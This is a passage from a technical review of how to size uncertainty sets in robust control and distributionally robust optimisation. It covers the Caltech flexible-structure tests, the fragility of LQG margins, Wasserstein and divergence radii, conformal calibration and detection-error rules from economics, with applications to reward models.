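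They also repeated the design with a cruder uncertainty set. A spring can only be stiffer or softer than expected, but the standard software treated the error as a complex number, which allows timing shifts that no spring would produce. For the largest stiffness range, this reduced the guaranteed performance from 23 to about 5. The radius was the same, so the loss came entirely from the extra plants in the set.

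For the second direction, engineers plot a *degradation curve*, which shows how a finished design's worst case deteriorates as the uncertainty set grows. In an example from *Robustness and Worst-Case Analysis*, MathWorks' guide to its control software, the curve shows the largest amplification of a disturbance. This is about 1 for the nominal plant, 1.2 at the uncertainty the engineer specified, and 2.5 at twice that uncertainty. At 2.3 times the specified uncertainty, the loop goes unstable. The first unit of uncertainty thus adds 0.2 to the worst case, and the second adds 1.3. If the engineer can accept an amplification of 1.8, the loop tolerates 1.7 times the specified uncertainty. The curve steepens because the worst-case sensitivity at a given frequency is $|S|/(1 - k|wT|)$ when the uncertainty is $k$ times as large, and the denominator shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows.

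Li applied the second approach to a controller for the X-29A, a NASA research aircraft. The value of $\mu$ was below 1 at every frequency and far below it at high ones, so the controller could tolerate more error than its designer had allowed for. Li's method enlarges the uncertainty weights at each frequency as far as the test allows. Errors come from the actuators, the sensors and unmodelled vibration, and more allowance for one source can leave less for another. There is therefore no single largest set, and the result depends on where the engineer thinks large errors are most likely.

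*Margins* are a simpler version of the same idea. The gain margins are the factors by which the plant's gain may rise or fall before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop tolerates. A phase margin of 30 degrees at 5 rad/s allows about 0.1 seconds of extra delay. A loop may tolerate a change in gain and a change in phase separately but become unstable when both happen together. The *disk margin* covers such combinations. A disk margin of $m$ means that the loop remains stable for every change of gain and phase inside a disk in the complex plane that runs from $1/m$ to $m$ on the real axis.

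### The Caltech flexible structure

Balas and Doyle tested how the choice of uncertainty set affects a real machine. They reported the results in 1990 and again in *Robustness and Performance Trade-offs in Control Design for Flexible Structures* (Balas and Doyle, 1994). They ran the tests because large structures in space would be very flexible and vibrate for a long time after a disturbance, and tests on the ground could not show exactly how they would behave in orbit (Balas, 1990, *Robust Control of Flexible Structures*).

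The structure at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) was a two-storey tower of thin aluminium columns, 1.65 metres tall and hung from the ceiling so that the columns would not buckle. Three actuators, similar to loudspeaker coils, pushed along the diagonals of the first storey, and three accelerometers on the second platform measured the motion. A pulsed jet of air shook the tower, sweeping through the frequencies of its six main vibrations, which lay between 1.2 and 4.4 cycles per second. The model left out the columns' own vibrations, which were near 40 cycles per second.

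Balas and Doyle measured performance as the highest vibration peak with control, divided by the highest peak without it. A value of 1 means no improvement, and lower is better. For each uncertainty set, they tightened the performance requirement until $\mu$ was about 1. This gave the best performance they could guarantee with their method, which they compared with the measured result.

In the first series, the only allowance for error was extra sensor noise. They designed six controllers, mostly with increasing amounts of assumed noise. In simulations with the nominal model, all six were stable and performed as predicted. The first five had predicted values between 0.067 and 0.253, but all of them made the real tower unstable because their gain was too high at the frequencies of the vibrations missing from the model. The sixth assumed noise as large as the vibration peaks. It was stable on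 the real tower but sluggish, with a predicted value of 0.47 and a measured value of 0.87, so it removed only 13 per cent of the peak vibration.

Balas and Doyle then added a weight for unmodelled behaviour. The weight was small between 1 and 5 cycles per second, where the model was good, and large at higher frequencies. They kept it fixed and varied a second allowance, for relative error in either the plant's inputs or its outputs. Every controller in these two series was stable on the real tower.

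| Relative error allowed | Input error: predicted | Input error: measured | Output error: predicted | Output error: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.077 | 0.087 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| 2.25% | 0.091 | **0.073** | 0.091 | **0.072** |
| 4% | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.096 | 0.082 |
| 7.29% | 0.119 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 0.141 | 0.121 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| 14.44% | 0.172 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.084 |
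| 17% | 0.238 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.086 |
| 20.25% | 0.256 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.097 |
| 25% | 0.345 | 0.161 | 0.129 | 0.106 |

The best controllers allowed for an error of 2.25 per cent and reduced the highest peak by a factor of almost 14. But performance was not very sensitive to the exact allowance, and the measured value stayed between 0.072 and 0.091 for controllers that allowed for output errors of 1 to 17 per cent. Balas and Doyle give only one measurement per controller, and the values do not rise smoothly, so small differences between controllers may mean little. They conclude that engineers need a reasonable description of where errors enter, but may not need to know their precise size.

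Even the row marked 0 per cent includes the weight for unmodelled behaviour. The five unstable controllers failed because their designs made no allowance for one kind of error. Assuming more noise made up for this omission only once the assumed noise was as large as the vibration itself.

The performance given up to allow for an error also depended on where the error entered the model. A 25 per cent allowance on the inputs gave a predicted value of 0.345, compared with 0.129 for the same allowance on the outputs. Balas and Doyle think the output version described the real errors better. They had fitted the model one input at a time, which captured the effect of the inputs well but left small mismatches among the outputs. Allowing errors to spread between channels changed $\mu$ by only 1 to 3 per cent, far less than in the two-input example of the previous section.

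Comparing the predictions with the measurements also tests the set. The prediction is a worst case, so a real structure that belongs to the set should do at least as well. The controllers that allowed for input errors of 0 and 1 per cent did worse than predicted, so those sets did not include the tower. Every controller that allowed for 2.25 per cent or more did better than predicted, which is consistent with those sets but doesn't prove them right.

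### Designing with a radius of zero

*Linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control treats the nominal model as exact. The engineer chooses how heavily to penalise deviations and control effort, and assumes that disturbances and sensor noise are random with known variances. The best controller then estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements and acts on that estimate. If the controller can measure the whole state directly, the problem becomes the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), whose solution has good margins. The loop stays stable if the gain falls by half or the phase shifts by 60 degrees.

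Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, examined whether LQG controllers have any such guarantee. The whole abstract reads "There are none." Doyle's example is a plant with two state variables, a penalty $q$ on deviations and random disturbances of intensity $v$. Write $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and $h = 2 + \sqrt{4+v}$. If the real gain is $m$ times the nominal gain, the loop can be stable only if

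$$1 - \frac{f + h - 4}{2fh} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{fh}.$$

With $q = v = 1000$, the gain must lie between 0.972 and 1.0009 times its nominal value for the loop to stay stable. As $q$ and $v$ grow, both limits approach 1, so an arbitrarily small error in the gain can make the loop unstable, even though the controller is still optimal for the nominal plant. This happens because the estimate relies on the nominal gain to predict the effect of each input.

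Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of this example that runs in steps of 0.1 seconds. The optimal controller has gain margins of 0.9802 and 1.0007, so raising the gain by 0.07 per cent brings the system to the limit of stability. Its phase margin is 0.07 degrees. They then used reinforcement learning to find a controller, without giving the algorithm the plant's equations. The best learned controller performed 8.3 per cent worse than the optimal one and was almost as fragile, with gain margins of 0.9633 and 1.0109. Learning from the plant's behaviour gave little protection because every training run used the same plant.

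In this example, adding more random disturbances during training makes the margins smaller. Venkataraman and Seiler instead varied the plant's gain at random between training runs, by up to 40 per cent in either direction. Larger variation improved the margins but worsened performance. The size of the variation thus acts as the radius of an uncertainty set, although training optimises average performance over the varied plants, not worst-case performance.

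### When ignoring the error costs less

Doyle's example shows that a zero radius, which ignores model error, can be disastrous, but it is sometimes the better choice. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proposed the coarse-ID control described in the previous section. In its experiments, coarse-ID control stabilised plants in cases where controllers that ignored the error failed. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) showed that ignoring the error has the better guarantee once the error is small enough.

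Let $\varepsilon$ be a bound on the error in each of the two matrices that describe the plant. The bound on the extra cost, compared with a controller that uses the true matrices, is proportional to $\varepsilon$ for the robust controller and to $\varepsilon^2$ for the nominal controller. A hundred times as much data typically makes the error ten times smaller, which reduces the robust bound by a factor of 10 and the nominal bound by a factor of 100.

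The square appears because cost changes slowly near its minimum. In a simple example, a plant's position at each step is its last position plus the input plus random noise, and the cost is half the squared position plus the squared input. The best controller cancels half of the position at each step. Cancelling 45 per cent instead raises the cost by 0.7 per cent, and cancelling 40 per cent raises it by 3.1 per cent, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost.

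The nominal guarantee holds only under much stricter conditions. The result for the robust controller requires

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{5\,(1+\|K_\star\|)\,\Psi_\star},$$

where $K_\star$ is the best controller and $\Psi_\star$ is the most by which the resulting loop amplifies a disturbance. For the plant above, this allows errors of up to 0.067. The main theorem of Mania and colleagues allows at most 0.0027 for the same plant. Neither figure is the point at which the loop fails, since both come from cautious proofs, and this simple plant would tolerate much larger errors. But Dean and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments: the nominal controller did better when the error was small and was less reliable when it was larger. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

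Their result also covers LQG control, and it is consistent with Doyle's example because how small the error must be depends on the plant. In that example, the error that the nominal controller tolerates shrinks towards zero as the penalty and the disturbances grow. Zhang, Ukil and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty*, cite this fragility as a reason to design LQG controllers for a set of plants, even though the nominal approach can improve faster with data.

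How much performance a robust controller gives up also depends on the plant. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed controllers for random noise combined with disturbances from an adversary, then calculated how much performance these controllers lose when the adversary is absent. If the controller measures the whole state, the loss is small for plants that the inputs can easily push in every direction, but it can be large for plants with a direction in which the inputs have little effect. Engineers with the same model error but different plants might therefore reasonably choose uncertainty sets of different sizes.

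As a compromise, Dean and colleagues also tried a robust method that guaranteed only that the loop would be stable. When the error was small, it did better than their method that guaranteed a level of performance for the whole uncertainty set. Mania and colleagues explain that the stability requirement then no longer affects the design, so the method produces the nominal controller.

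## How can data fix the radius of a Wasserstein or divergence ball?

Rules for choosing a radius from data differ in what they guarantee. The strictest make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. Others protect only the decision, or pick the radius that performs best on held-out data. When the data have many dimensions, the strictest rules produce very large balls, although a much smaller ball may be enough to protect the decision.

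### Making the ball contain the true distribution

Suppose a designer has $N$ independent samples from an unknown distribution $P$. The ball is usually centred on the *empirical distribution* $\hat P_N$, which gives each sample a probability of $1/N$. Each decision has a loss (a negative reward) that depends on the outcome. The robust decision has the smallest worst-case average loss over the ball, written $\hat J$. If the ball contains $P$, the true average loss of the robust decision is at most $\hat J$. So if the ball contains $P$ with probability 95 per cent, this bound holds with probability at least 95 per cent.

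Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, calculated how large a Wasserstein ball this requires. They used a *concentration inequality*, which limits how far the empirical distribution is likely to be from the true one. For data with $d \ge 3$ dimensions and enough samples, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_N(\beta) = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/d}.$$

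Here $\beta$ is the acceptable probability that the ball misses $P$, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on $d$ and on how often extreme values occur. The formula is valid if the probability of extreme values falls exponentially fast, which is always true for data with a bounded range. It needs no other assumption about the shape of $P$, and the guarantee holds for a finite sample.

The exponent $1/d$ makes the radius shrink slowly in high dimensions. With 10 dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 ($2^{10}$) times as much data. Reward models represent text with vectors of thousands of numbers. Even with 1,000 dimensions, a million times as much data would shrink the radius by only 1.4 per cent. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move, and in a space that large a new point is usually far from every recorded one.

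Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn acknowledge that this radius is over-conservative in practice, for three reasons. The constants come from a cautious proof, so the ball misses $P$ much less often than $\beta$ allows. The bound on the loss may also hold even when the ball misses $P$. Finally, the formula gives the same radius for every dataset of a given size, whatever the sample values.

Knowing more about $P$ allows a smaller set. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider data whose components are independent, such as the disturbances acting on separate robots. They build a ball for each component and allow only joint distributions in which the components remain independent. With ten one-dimensional components, each ball's radius shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the radii takes four times as much data, instead of the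 1,024 times needed for a single ball over all ten dimensions. The confidence levels multiply, so ten balls at 95 per cent would all contain their true distributions only 60 per cent of the time, and each ball needs about 99.5 per cent to give 95 per cent overall. This gain seems hard to get for text, where the features of a response are closely related.

### Covering only the decision

A designer usually needs a good decision more than a good description of $P$. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, points out that the smallest radius at which the bound on the loss is reliable is never larger than the smallest radius at which the ball contains $P$. But the first radius depends on the loss and the available decisions, so a radius that is right for one problem may be wrong for another with the same data.

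Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, calculate a radius of this kind for problems in which the decision is a set of parameters $\theta$, such as the weights in a regression. They define

$$R_N(\theta) = \min\{\, D(P', \hat P_N) : \theta \text{ is the best choice under } P' \,\},$$

where $D$ is the cost of moving probability. This is the least one would have to change the data to make $\theta$ the right answer. Let $\theta_\star$ be the best choice under the true distribution. The rule sets the radius at the 95th percentile of $R_N(\theta_\star)$, so that with 95 per cent probability the ball contains some distribution under which $\theta_\star$ is best. That distribution need not resemble $P$ in any other way.

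Estimating an average is the simplest case. Suppose the sample average is 2.1 and the true average is 2.0. Moving every sample down by 0.1 gives a distribution with an average of 2.0, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the original, and no closer distribution has that average. The radius therefore only has to cover the likely error in the sample average. With 1,000 samples and a standard deviation of 1, that error is below 0.062 with 95 per cent probability, so the radius is 0.062.

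In practice $\theta_\star$ is unknown, so Blanchet and colleagues derive the large-sample distribution of $R_N(\theta_\star)$ and estimate any unknown quantities in it, such as the standard deviation here, from the data. For a fixed number of dimensions, the resulting radius typically shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$. The table compares this radius with the concentration radius in 10 dimensions, with both scaled to 1 at 1,000 samples.

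| Samples | Concentration radius, 10 dimensions | Profile-inference radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Blanchet and colleagues also show that some common training methods already use a Wasserstein ball. In *logistic regression*, a model predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features. If the adversary may move the features but not change the labels, the worst-case training loss is exactly

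$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i}\big) + \delta\,\|\theta\|,$$

where $x_i$ are the features, $y_i = \pm 1$ is the label and $\delta$ is the radius. The second term is a penalty on the size of the weights, which statisticians have long used to prevent overfitting. A Bradley–Terry reward model that is linear in fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. For such a model, choosing the radius of this ball is the same as choosing the strength of the weight penalty.

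A similar equivalence holds for the *square-root LASSO*, a regression method that favours models with few predictors. The radius rule then gives a penalty proportional to $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2d)/\sqrt N$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level and $d$ is the number of predictors. At 95 per cent confidence, going from 10 predictors to 1,000 raises the penalty by only about 45 per cent. In tests on simulated and real data, the rule did about as well as trying many penalties and keeping the best, and it needed only one fit.

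### Divergence balls and the chi-squared quantile

For a divergence ball, *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) sets the radius at $\rho/N$, where $\rho$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. For 95 per cent confidence, $\rho$ is $1.96^2$, or 3.84. This formula is for the chi-squared divergence. The KL divergence between nearby distributions is about half as large, so its radius is $\rho/(2N)$. With $N = 1{,}000$ samples, the two radii are 0.0038 and 0.0019. A designer who needs only an upper limit on the loss can replace 3.84 with 2.71.

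These are small balls. If 550 of 1,000 labellers prefer response A to response B, the ball allows true preference rates between about 52 and 58 per cent. A reversal to 45 per cent would have a KL divergence of 0.020, ten times the radius. With only 100 comparisons the radius would be 0.019, and the reversal would lie just outside the ball. (Economists have a related rule, which sets the radius by how hard it would be for a statistical test to detect the error.)

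Duchi and colleagues show what such a ball does to the objective. For large $N$, the worst-case average loss is approximately

$$\text{average loss} + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{N}\,\text{variance of the loss}}.$$

At $\rho = 3.84$, the second term is the familiar margin of error, 1.96 standard errors. For a loss with a standard deviation of 1 and 1,000 samples, it is 0.062, the same as the profile-inference radius for an average. The adversary needs only small changes to reach this worst case. An outcome one standard deviation worse than average gets about 6 per cent more weight, and one that is two standard deviations worse gets about 12 per cent more. The robust decision can differ from the ordinary one because the second term is smaller for decisions whose losses vary less.

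This guarantee holds even if the ball does not contain $P$, because it concerns only the average loss under $P$. A divergence ball contains only reweightings of the recorded points, and a continuous $P$ gives each of those points zero probability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore conclude that a KL ball around the empirical distribution contains $P$ with probability zero, whatever the ball's radius. However, some reweighting usually has the same average loss as $P$, and the chi-squared radius is just large enough for the ball to include it 95 per cent of the time.

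A designer who wants to cover several averages at once needs a larger radius. For ten averages, the chi-squared distribution has ten degrees of freedom and a 95 per cent quantile of 18.3, so the KL radius at 1,000 samples rises from 0.0019 to 0.0092. This increase is much smaller than the effect of dimension on the concentration radius.

With these intervals, the designer does not have to estimate the variance separately, because the reweighting accounts for it. Kuhn and colleagues note that the intervals are typically asymmetric, which suits skewed data, and that the bound cannot be negative if no loss is negative. However, the stated probability is exact only in the limit of many samples, and Blanchet and colleagues cite evidence that the classical version of the method can have coverage that is too low in some settings. The two-sided result also requires the problem to have a single best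 decision.

In *Distributionally Robust Learning*, Chen and Paschalidis (2020) warn that restricting the ball to recorded outcomes could hurt performance on new cases. This is the more serious limitation for reward learning, because a chi-squared radius limits the average error only over responses similar to those recorded.

### Choosing the radius by performance

A more direct method is to try several radii and see which works best. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend this over their own concentration formula, and they tested it on a simulated investment problem. An investor sees between 30 and 3,000 past returns, then divides money among ten assets, some with higher average returns and higher risk than others. As the radius grew, the robust portfolio moved towards equal shares in all ten assets, much as the largest budget in the three-response example spread the policy over A, B and C.

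The true performance of the portfolio improved as the radius grew, up to a critical value, and then got worse. Near the same critical value, the probability that the bound $\hat J$ held rose sharply towards 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it. The pattern suggests that once the bound is reliable, a larger ball mostly adds unnecessary caution.

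An investor cannot observe the true performance, so they compared three ways of estimating a good radius:

- With the *holdout* method, one computes portfolios from 80 per cent of the data at many radii and keeps the one that does best on the remaining 20 per cent.
- With *five-fold cross-validation*, one repeats this five times with a different fifth held back each time, averages the five radii and then uses all the data.
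- With the *bootstrap*, one draws new datasets at random from the original, with repetition, and picks the smallest radius at which the bound holds in, say, 90 per cent of them. The samples missing from each new dataset provide the test.

Portfolios from the holdout method tended to do better than those that ignored the uncertainty. Cross-validation improved performance slightly more and made the bounds considerably more reliable, but took five times as much computation. The bootstrap was somewhat too cautious, since its bounds held more often than the target of 75 or 90 per cent. The radii from all three methods shrank roughly like $N^{-1/2}$, where $N$ is the number of samples. Going from 30 to 3,000 samples at this rate reduces the radius by a factor of 10, whereas the concentration formula for ten dimensions would reduce it by a factor of only 1.6.

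Choosing the radius with the best average performance may still give too little protection. In *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) instead consider both the average reward on new data and the variance of that reward, which measures how sensitive the reward is to errors in the model. They show that a little robustness reduces the variance much more than it reduces the average.

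For example, suppose a decision $x$ between 0 and 1 earns $2x - x^2$ on average, with a standard deviation of $x$. The average is highest at $x = 1$, where it and the standard deviation both equal 1. Reducing $x$ to 0.9 lowers the standard deviation by 10 per cent but the average by only 1 per cent because, as with the control costs in the previous section, the average changes slowly near its best value. Reducing $x$ to 0.5 lowers the standard deviation by 50 per cent and the average by 25 per cent, so further caution gives up more of the average for the same reduction in standard deviation.

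Gotoh and colleagues use the bootstrap to plot average reward against its variance for many levels of robustness. The resulting frontier resembles the degradation curve that control engineers plot. The designer has to decide how much average reward a given reduction in variance is worth and pick a point on the frontier, ideally before the average starts to fall quickly. In the paper's examples, a fixed confidence level such as 90 per cent could be very conservative, while maximising the estimated average often gave too little robustness.

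### Learning the radius from similar problems

A designer who faces many similar problems can learn from earlier ones how large the ball needs to be. Guo trains one model to predict the distribution at the centre of the ball and another to predict the radius from features such as the sample size and the volatility of the data. The second model sometimes predicts too small a radius, so Guo corrects the radius with conformal prediction, the method described earlier for new wing designs.

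Here each calibration error is a *shortfall*, the true distance from the centre to the correct distribution minus the predicted radius. With $T$ calibration problems, Guo adds the $k$-th smallest shortfall to every new predicted radius, where $k$ is $(T+1)(1-\beta)$ rounded up. As before, the guarantee requires the new problem to be exchangeable with the calibration problems.

For a 95 per cent guarantee, the method needs at least 19 calibration problems. With fewer, only an infinite radius keeps the guarantee. This happened in Guo's test on real financial data, which had only 12 calibration periods. The method also needs the true distance for each calibration problem, or a safe overestimate of it, so Guo mostly used simulated problems whose true distributions were known.

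The table shows results from simulations of an investment problem and the *newsvendor* problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand and loses money on both unsold goods and missed sales. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best decision for the true distribution. The bootstrap sets are centred on the data and the other three on Guo's predicted distribution.

| Problem | Rule for the radius | Sets containing the true distribution | Average radius | Average regret |
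|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | Bootstrap | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Newsvendor | Learned, uncorrected | 95.6% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Newsvendor | Learned, corrected | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Newsvendor | Fixed | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |
| Investment | Bootstrap | 0.0% | 0.029 | 0.00329 |
| Investment | Learned, uncorrected | 80.9% | 0.130 | 0.00329 |
| Investment | Learned, corrected | 95.3% | 0.138 | 0.00329 |
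| Investment | Fixed | 100.0% | 1.119 | 0.00329 |

In the investment problem, the correction raised coverage from 81 to 95 per cent with a slightly larger radius. (The percentages for this problem are approximate, because Guo estimated the distances numerically and many of the calculations did not fully converge.) But the correction did not detectably improve the decisions. The bootstrap sets essentially never contained the true distribution, yet they led to the same regret, and their bounds on the loss held every time. This is strong evidence against judging a radius only by whether the ball contains the true distribution.

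In the newsvendor problem, the learned sets had higher coverage than the bootstrap sets but almost twice the regret. The higher regret came from Guo's predicted centre, which led to worse orders than the raw data did. The radius did not cause it, since the three rules with the same centre gave the same regret.

### When the radius does not change the decision

The radius does not change the best order in the newsvendor problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that for a convex loss and unrestricted outcomes, the worst-case average loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the ordinary average plus $\kappa\varepsilon$, where $\kappa$ is the steepest slope of the loss. In the newsvendor problem this slope is the same for every order, so a larger radius adds the same amount to the worst-case loss of each order.

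Classification has a similar problem with divergence balls. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that robust training can return the same classifier as ordinary training. The reason is easiest to see when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The adversary's best strategy is then to give more weight to the examples that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier with error rate $e$ and a chi-squared ball of radius $r$, the worst-case error rate is

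$$e + \sqrt{r\,e\,(1-e)},$$

until it reaches 1. This rises with $e$, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. With $r = 1$, for example, error rates of 10 and 20 per cent become 40 and 60 per cent. A larger radius makes both numbers worse without changing which classifier is better, unless it is so large that both reach 100 per cent.

Yet the two classifiers might respond very differently to a realistic change. Suppose the first is wrong on every example from one group of users, who provide 10 per cent of the data, and right on all the others, while the second is wrong on 20 per cent of the examples from every group. If that one group grows to half of all users, the first classifier's error rate rises to 50 per cent and the second's stays at 20. Robust training over the divergence ball would still choose the first, because the ball lets the adversary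 put more weight on exactly the examples the second classifier gets wrong, even though no plausible change in the users would single out those examples.

Hu and colleagues extend the result to some of the smooth losses used in practice, if the model is flexible enough. To fix the problem, they let the adversary change only the proportions of groups that the designer names in advance, which is another way to add structure to an uncertainty set. The result matters for reward models because predicting which of two responses people prefer is a classification problem. A divergence ball around the preference data might change the size of the predicted rewards but not their order, in which case changing the radius would do little to correct a response that the model wrongly ranks first.

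### Calibration data and deployment

All these rules assume that the calibration data resemble the cases in which the decision will be used. The concentration, profile-inference and chi-squared radii assume that the samples are drawn from the distribution of those cases, although Duchi and colleagues also allow short-term dependence between samples. Cross-validation tests each radius on data from the same source as the training data. Conformal prediction requires new problems to resemble the old ones.

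Guo measured how often corrected sets contain the true distribution when new problems differ from the calibration problems. In a test with a model that predicted the distribution from current conditions, sets with a 95 per cent target contained the true distribution 94.7 per cent of the time under familiar conditions, but only 91.0 and 76.2 per cent of the time under two kinds of conditions outside the calibration range. When the prediction model had the wrong form for the new problems, coverage was 19.4 per cent. Even without any shift, coverage in the newsvendor test ranged from 84 to 98 per cent across different kinds of demand and sample sizes.

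A designer who sees errors soon after they happen can adjust the radius. In another of Guo's tests, the distribution changed abruptly partway through 1,500 time steps. A method that enlarged the ball after each miss and shrank it after successes achieved 94.9 per cent coverage overall and recovered 123 steps after the change. A fixed correction achieved 59.3 per cent and never recovered. To do this for a reward model, developers would need new, reliable judgements of the current policy's responses throughout training.

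Fresh labels would still contain any bias the labellers share, such as the preference for length that raised A's score in the three-response example. The concentration, profile-inference and chi-squared radii all shrink towards zero as the sample grows, because they allow only for sampling error. They would be smaller with 10,000 comparisons than with 100, but the error of 0.7 in A's reward would remain the same.

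## Can the limits of statistical detection fix the radius?

Economists have proposed making the set just large enough to include every model that the data could not reliably distinguish from the nominal one. This makes the radius easier to discuss by expressing an abstract distance as the probability of a mistake in telling models apart. Applied to a reward model, the rule would put moderate limits on the possible rewards for responses that people have compared many times, and no limit on those for responses unlike any they have compared.

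### A malevolent choice of model

Many economic models assume that the people in them know exactly how the economy works. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used robust control to drop this assumption. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe a decision maker who has one fully specified model but doubts it, and who imagines a "malevolent agent" choosing a worse one. In the simplest form, the decision maker picks an action $a$ with utility $u(a,z)$ in outcome $z$, and solves

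$$\max_a \min_P \; \mathbb{E}_P[u(a,z)] + \theta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\hat P),$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal model. The malevolent agent wants the total to be small, so the penalty $\theta$ discourages it from moving far from $\hat P$. Its best choice multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-u(a,z)/\theta}$ and rescales, which makes bad outcomes more likely. Economists call these *multiplier preferences*.

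Suppose an action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The malevolent agent raises the chance of a payoff of 0 from 50 to 55 per cent when $\theta = 5$, and to 73 per cent when $\theta = 1$.

An alternative is to drop the penalty and limit the KL divergence to a radius $\eta$. Hansen and colleagues show that the two problems are closely linked, with $\theta$ equal to the rate at which worst-case utility falls as the radius grows. But the value of $\theta$ that matches a given radius depends on the size of the stakes. If the action yields a utility of 10 or 0 instead of 1 or 0, the same $\theta = 5$ makes the bad outcome 88 per cent likely, and the KL divergence rises from 0.005 to 0.33. $\theta$ alone is therefore a poor measure of how much model error the decision maker fears.

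### Detection error probabilities

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, choose $\theta$ by asking how easily data would expose the worst-case model. Imagine an analyst who has $N$ observations and knows that either the nominal model or the worst-case model produced them. The analyst considers the two equally likely beforehand and picks the one that makes the data more probable. The *detection error probability* is the chance of picking the wrong one:

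$$p = \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{picks worst case} \mid \text{nominal is true}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{picks nominal} \mid \text{worst case is true}).$$

At $p = 50$ per cent, the data cannot distinguish the models. If $p$ is very small, the decision maker is guarding against a model that the data would already have ruled out, and should raise $\theta$.

The calculation is simple if each observation is normally distributed and the worst-case model shifts its mean by $h$ standard deviations. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then also normal, with variance $h^2N$ and a mean of $h^2N/2$ in favour of the true model. The analyst errs when it falls on the wrong side of zero. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on the method, gives the result:

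$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{h\sqrt N}{2}\right), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{h^2}{2} \text{ per observation},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table shows the shifts for 200 observations.

| Detection error probability | Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | KL per observation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.016 |
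| 5% | 0.23 | 0.027 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.054 |

Anderson and colleagues also used 200 observations, or 50 years of quarterly data. They regarded shifts somewhat below 0.2, where the error probability is about 10 per cent, as difficult to detect and a shift of 0.4 as easy. They wanted to know why investors demand so much extra return for holding risky assets, and concluded that fear of hard-to-detect model errors could explain a substantial part of that extra return.

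At 10 per cent, the KL radius is about 1.7 times the radius the chi-squared rule gives for 95 per cent confidence. Both radii shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

### Chernoff entropy

For more complicated models, the exact error probability can be hard to calculate, so Anderson and colleagues also use an upper bound. With equal prior odds, the error probability is half the overlap between the two distributions of the data, found by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for every possible dataset. The smaller of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is never more than $a^s b^{1-s}$ for any $s$ between 0 and 1. For independent observations, this gives

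$$p \le \tfrac12 e^{-CN}, \qquad C = -\min_{0\le s\le 1} \log \sum_z P(z)^s \hat P(z)^{1-s}.$$

$C$ is the *Chernoff entropy*, the rate at which the bound shrinks as data accumulate. For a shift in a normal mean it is $h^2/8$, a quarter of the KL divergence. The bound is loose. For a shift of 0.18 and 200 observations, the bound is 22 per cent, but the true error probability is 10 per cent.

Hansen and Sargent (2016), in *Sets of Models and Prices of Uncertainty*, turn this rate into a half-life, the number of extra observations that would halve the bound. A shift of 0.18 has a half-life of about 170 observations. Their nominal model of American consumption, fitted to data from 1948 to 2015, has long-run growth of 0.50 per cent a quarter. In the worst case, growth falls to 0.22 per cent with a half-life of 120 quarters, 0.14 per cent with 80 and 0.07 per cent with 60. Even the 120-quarter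 half-life allows long-run growth to fall by more than half, because slow changes in growth are hard to detect in noisy data.

### From two error rates to a radius

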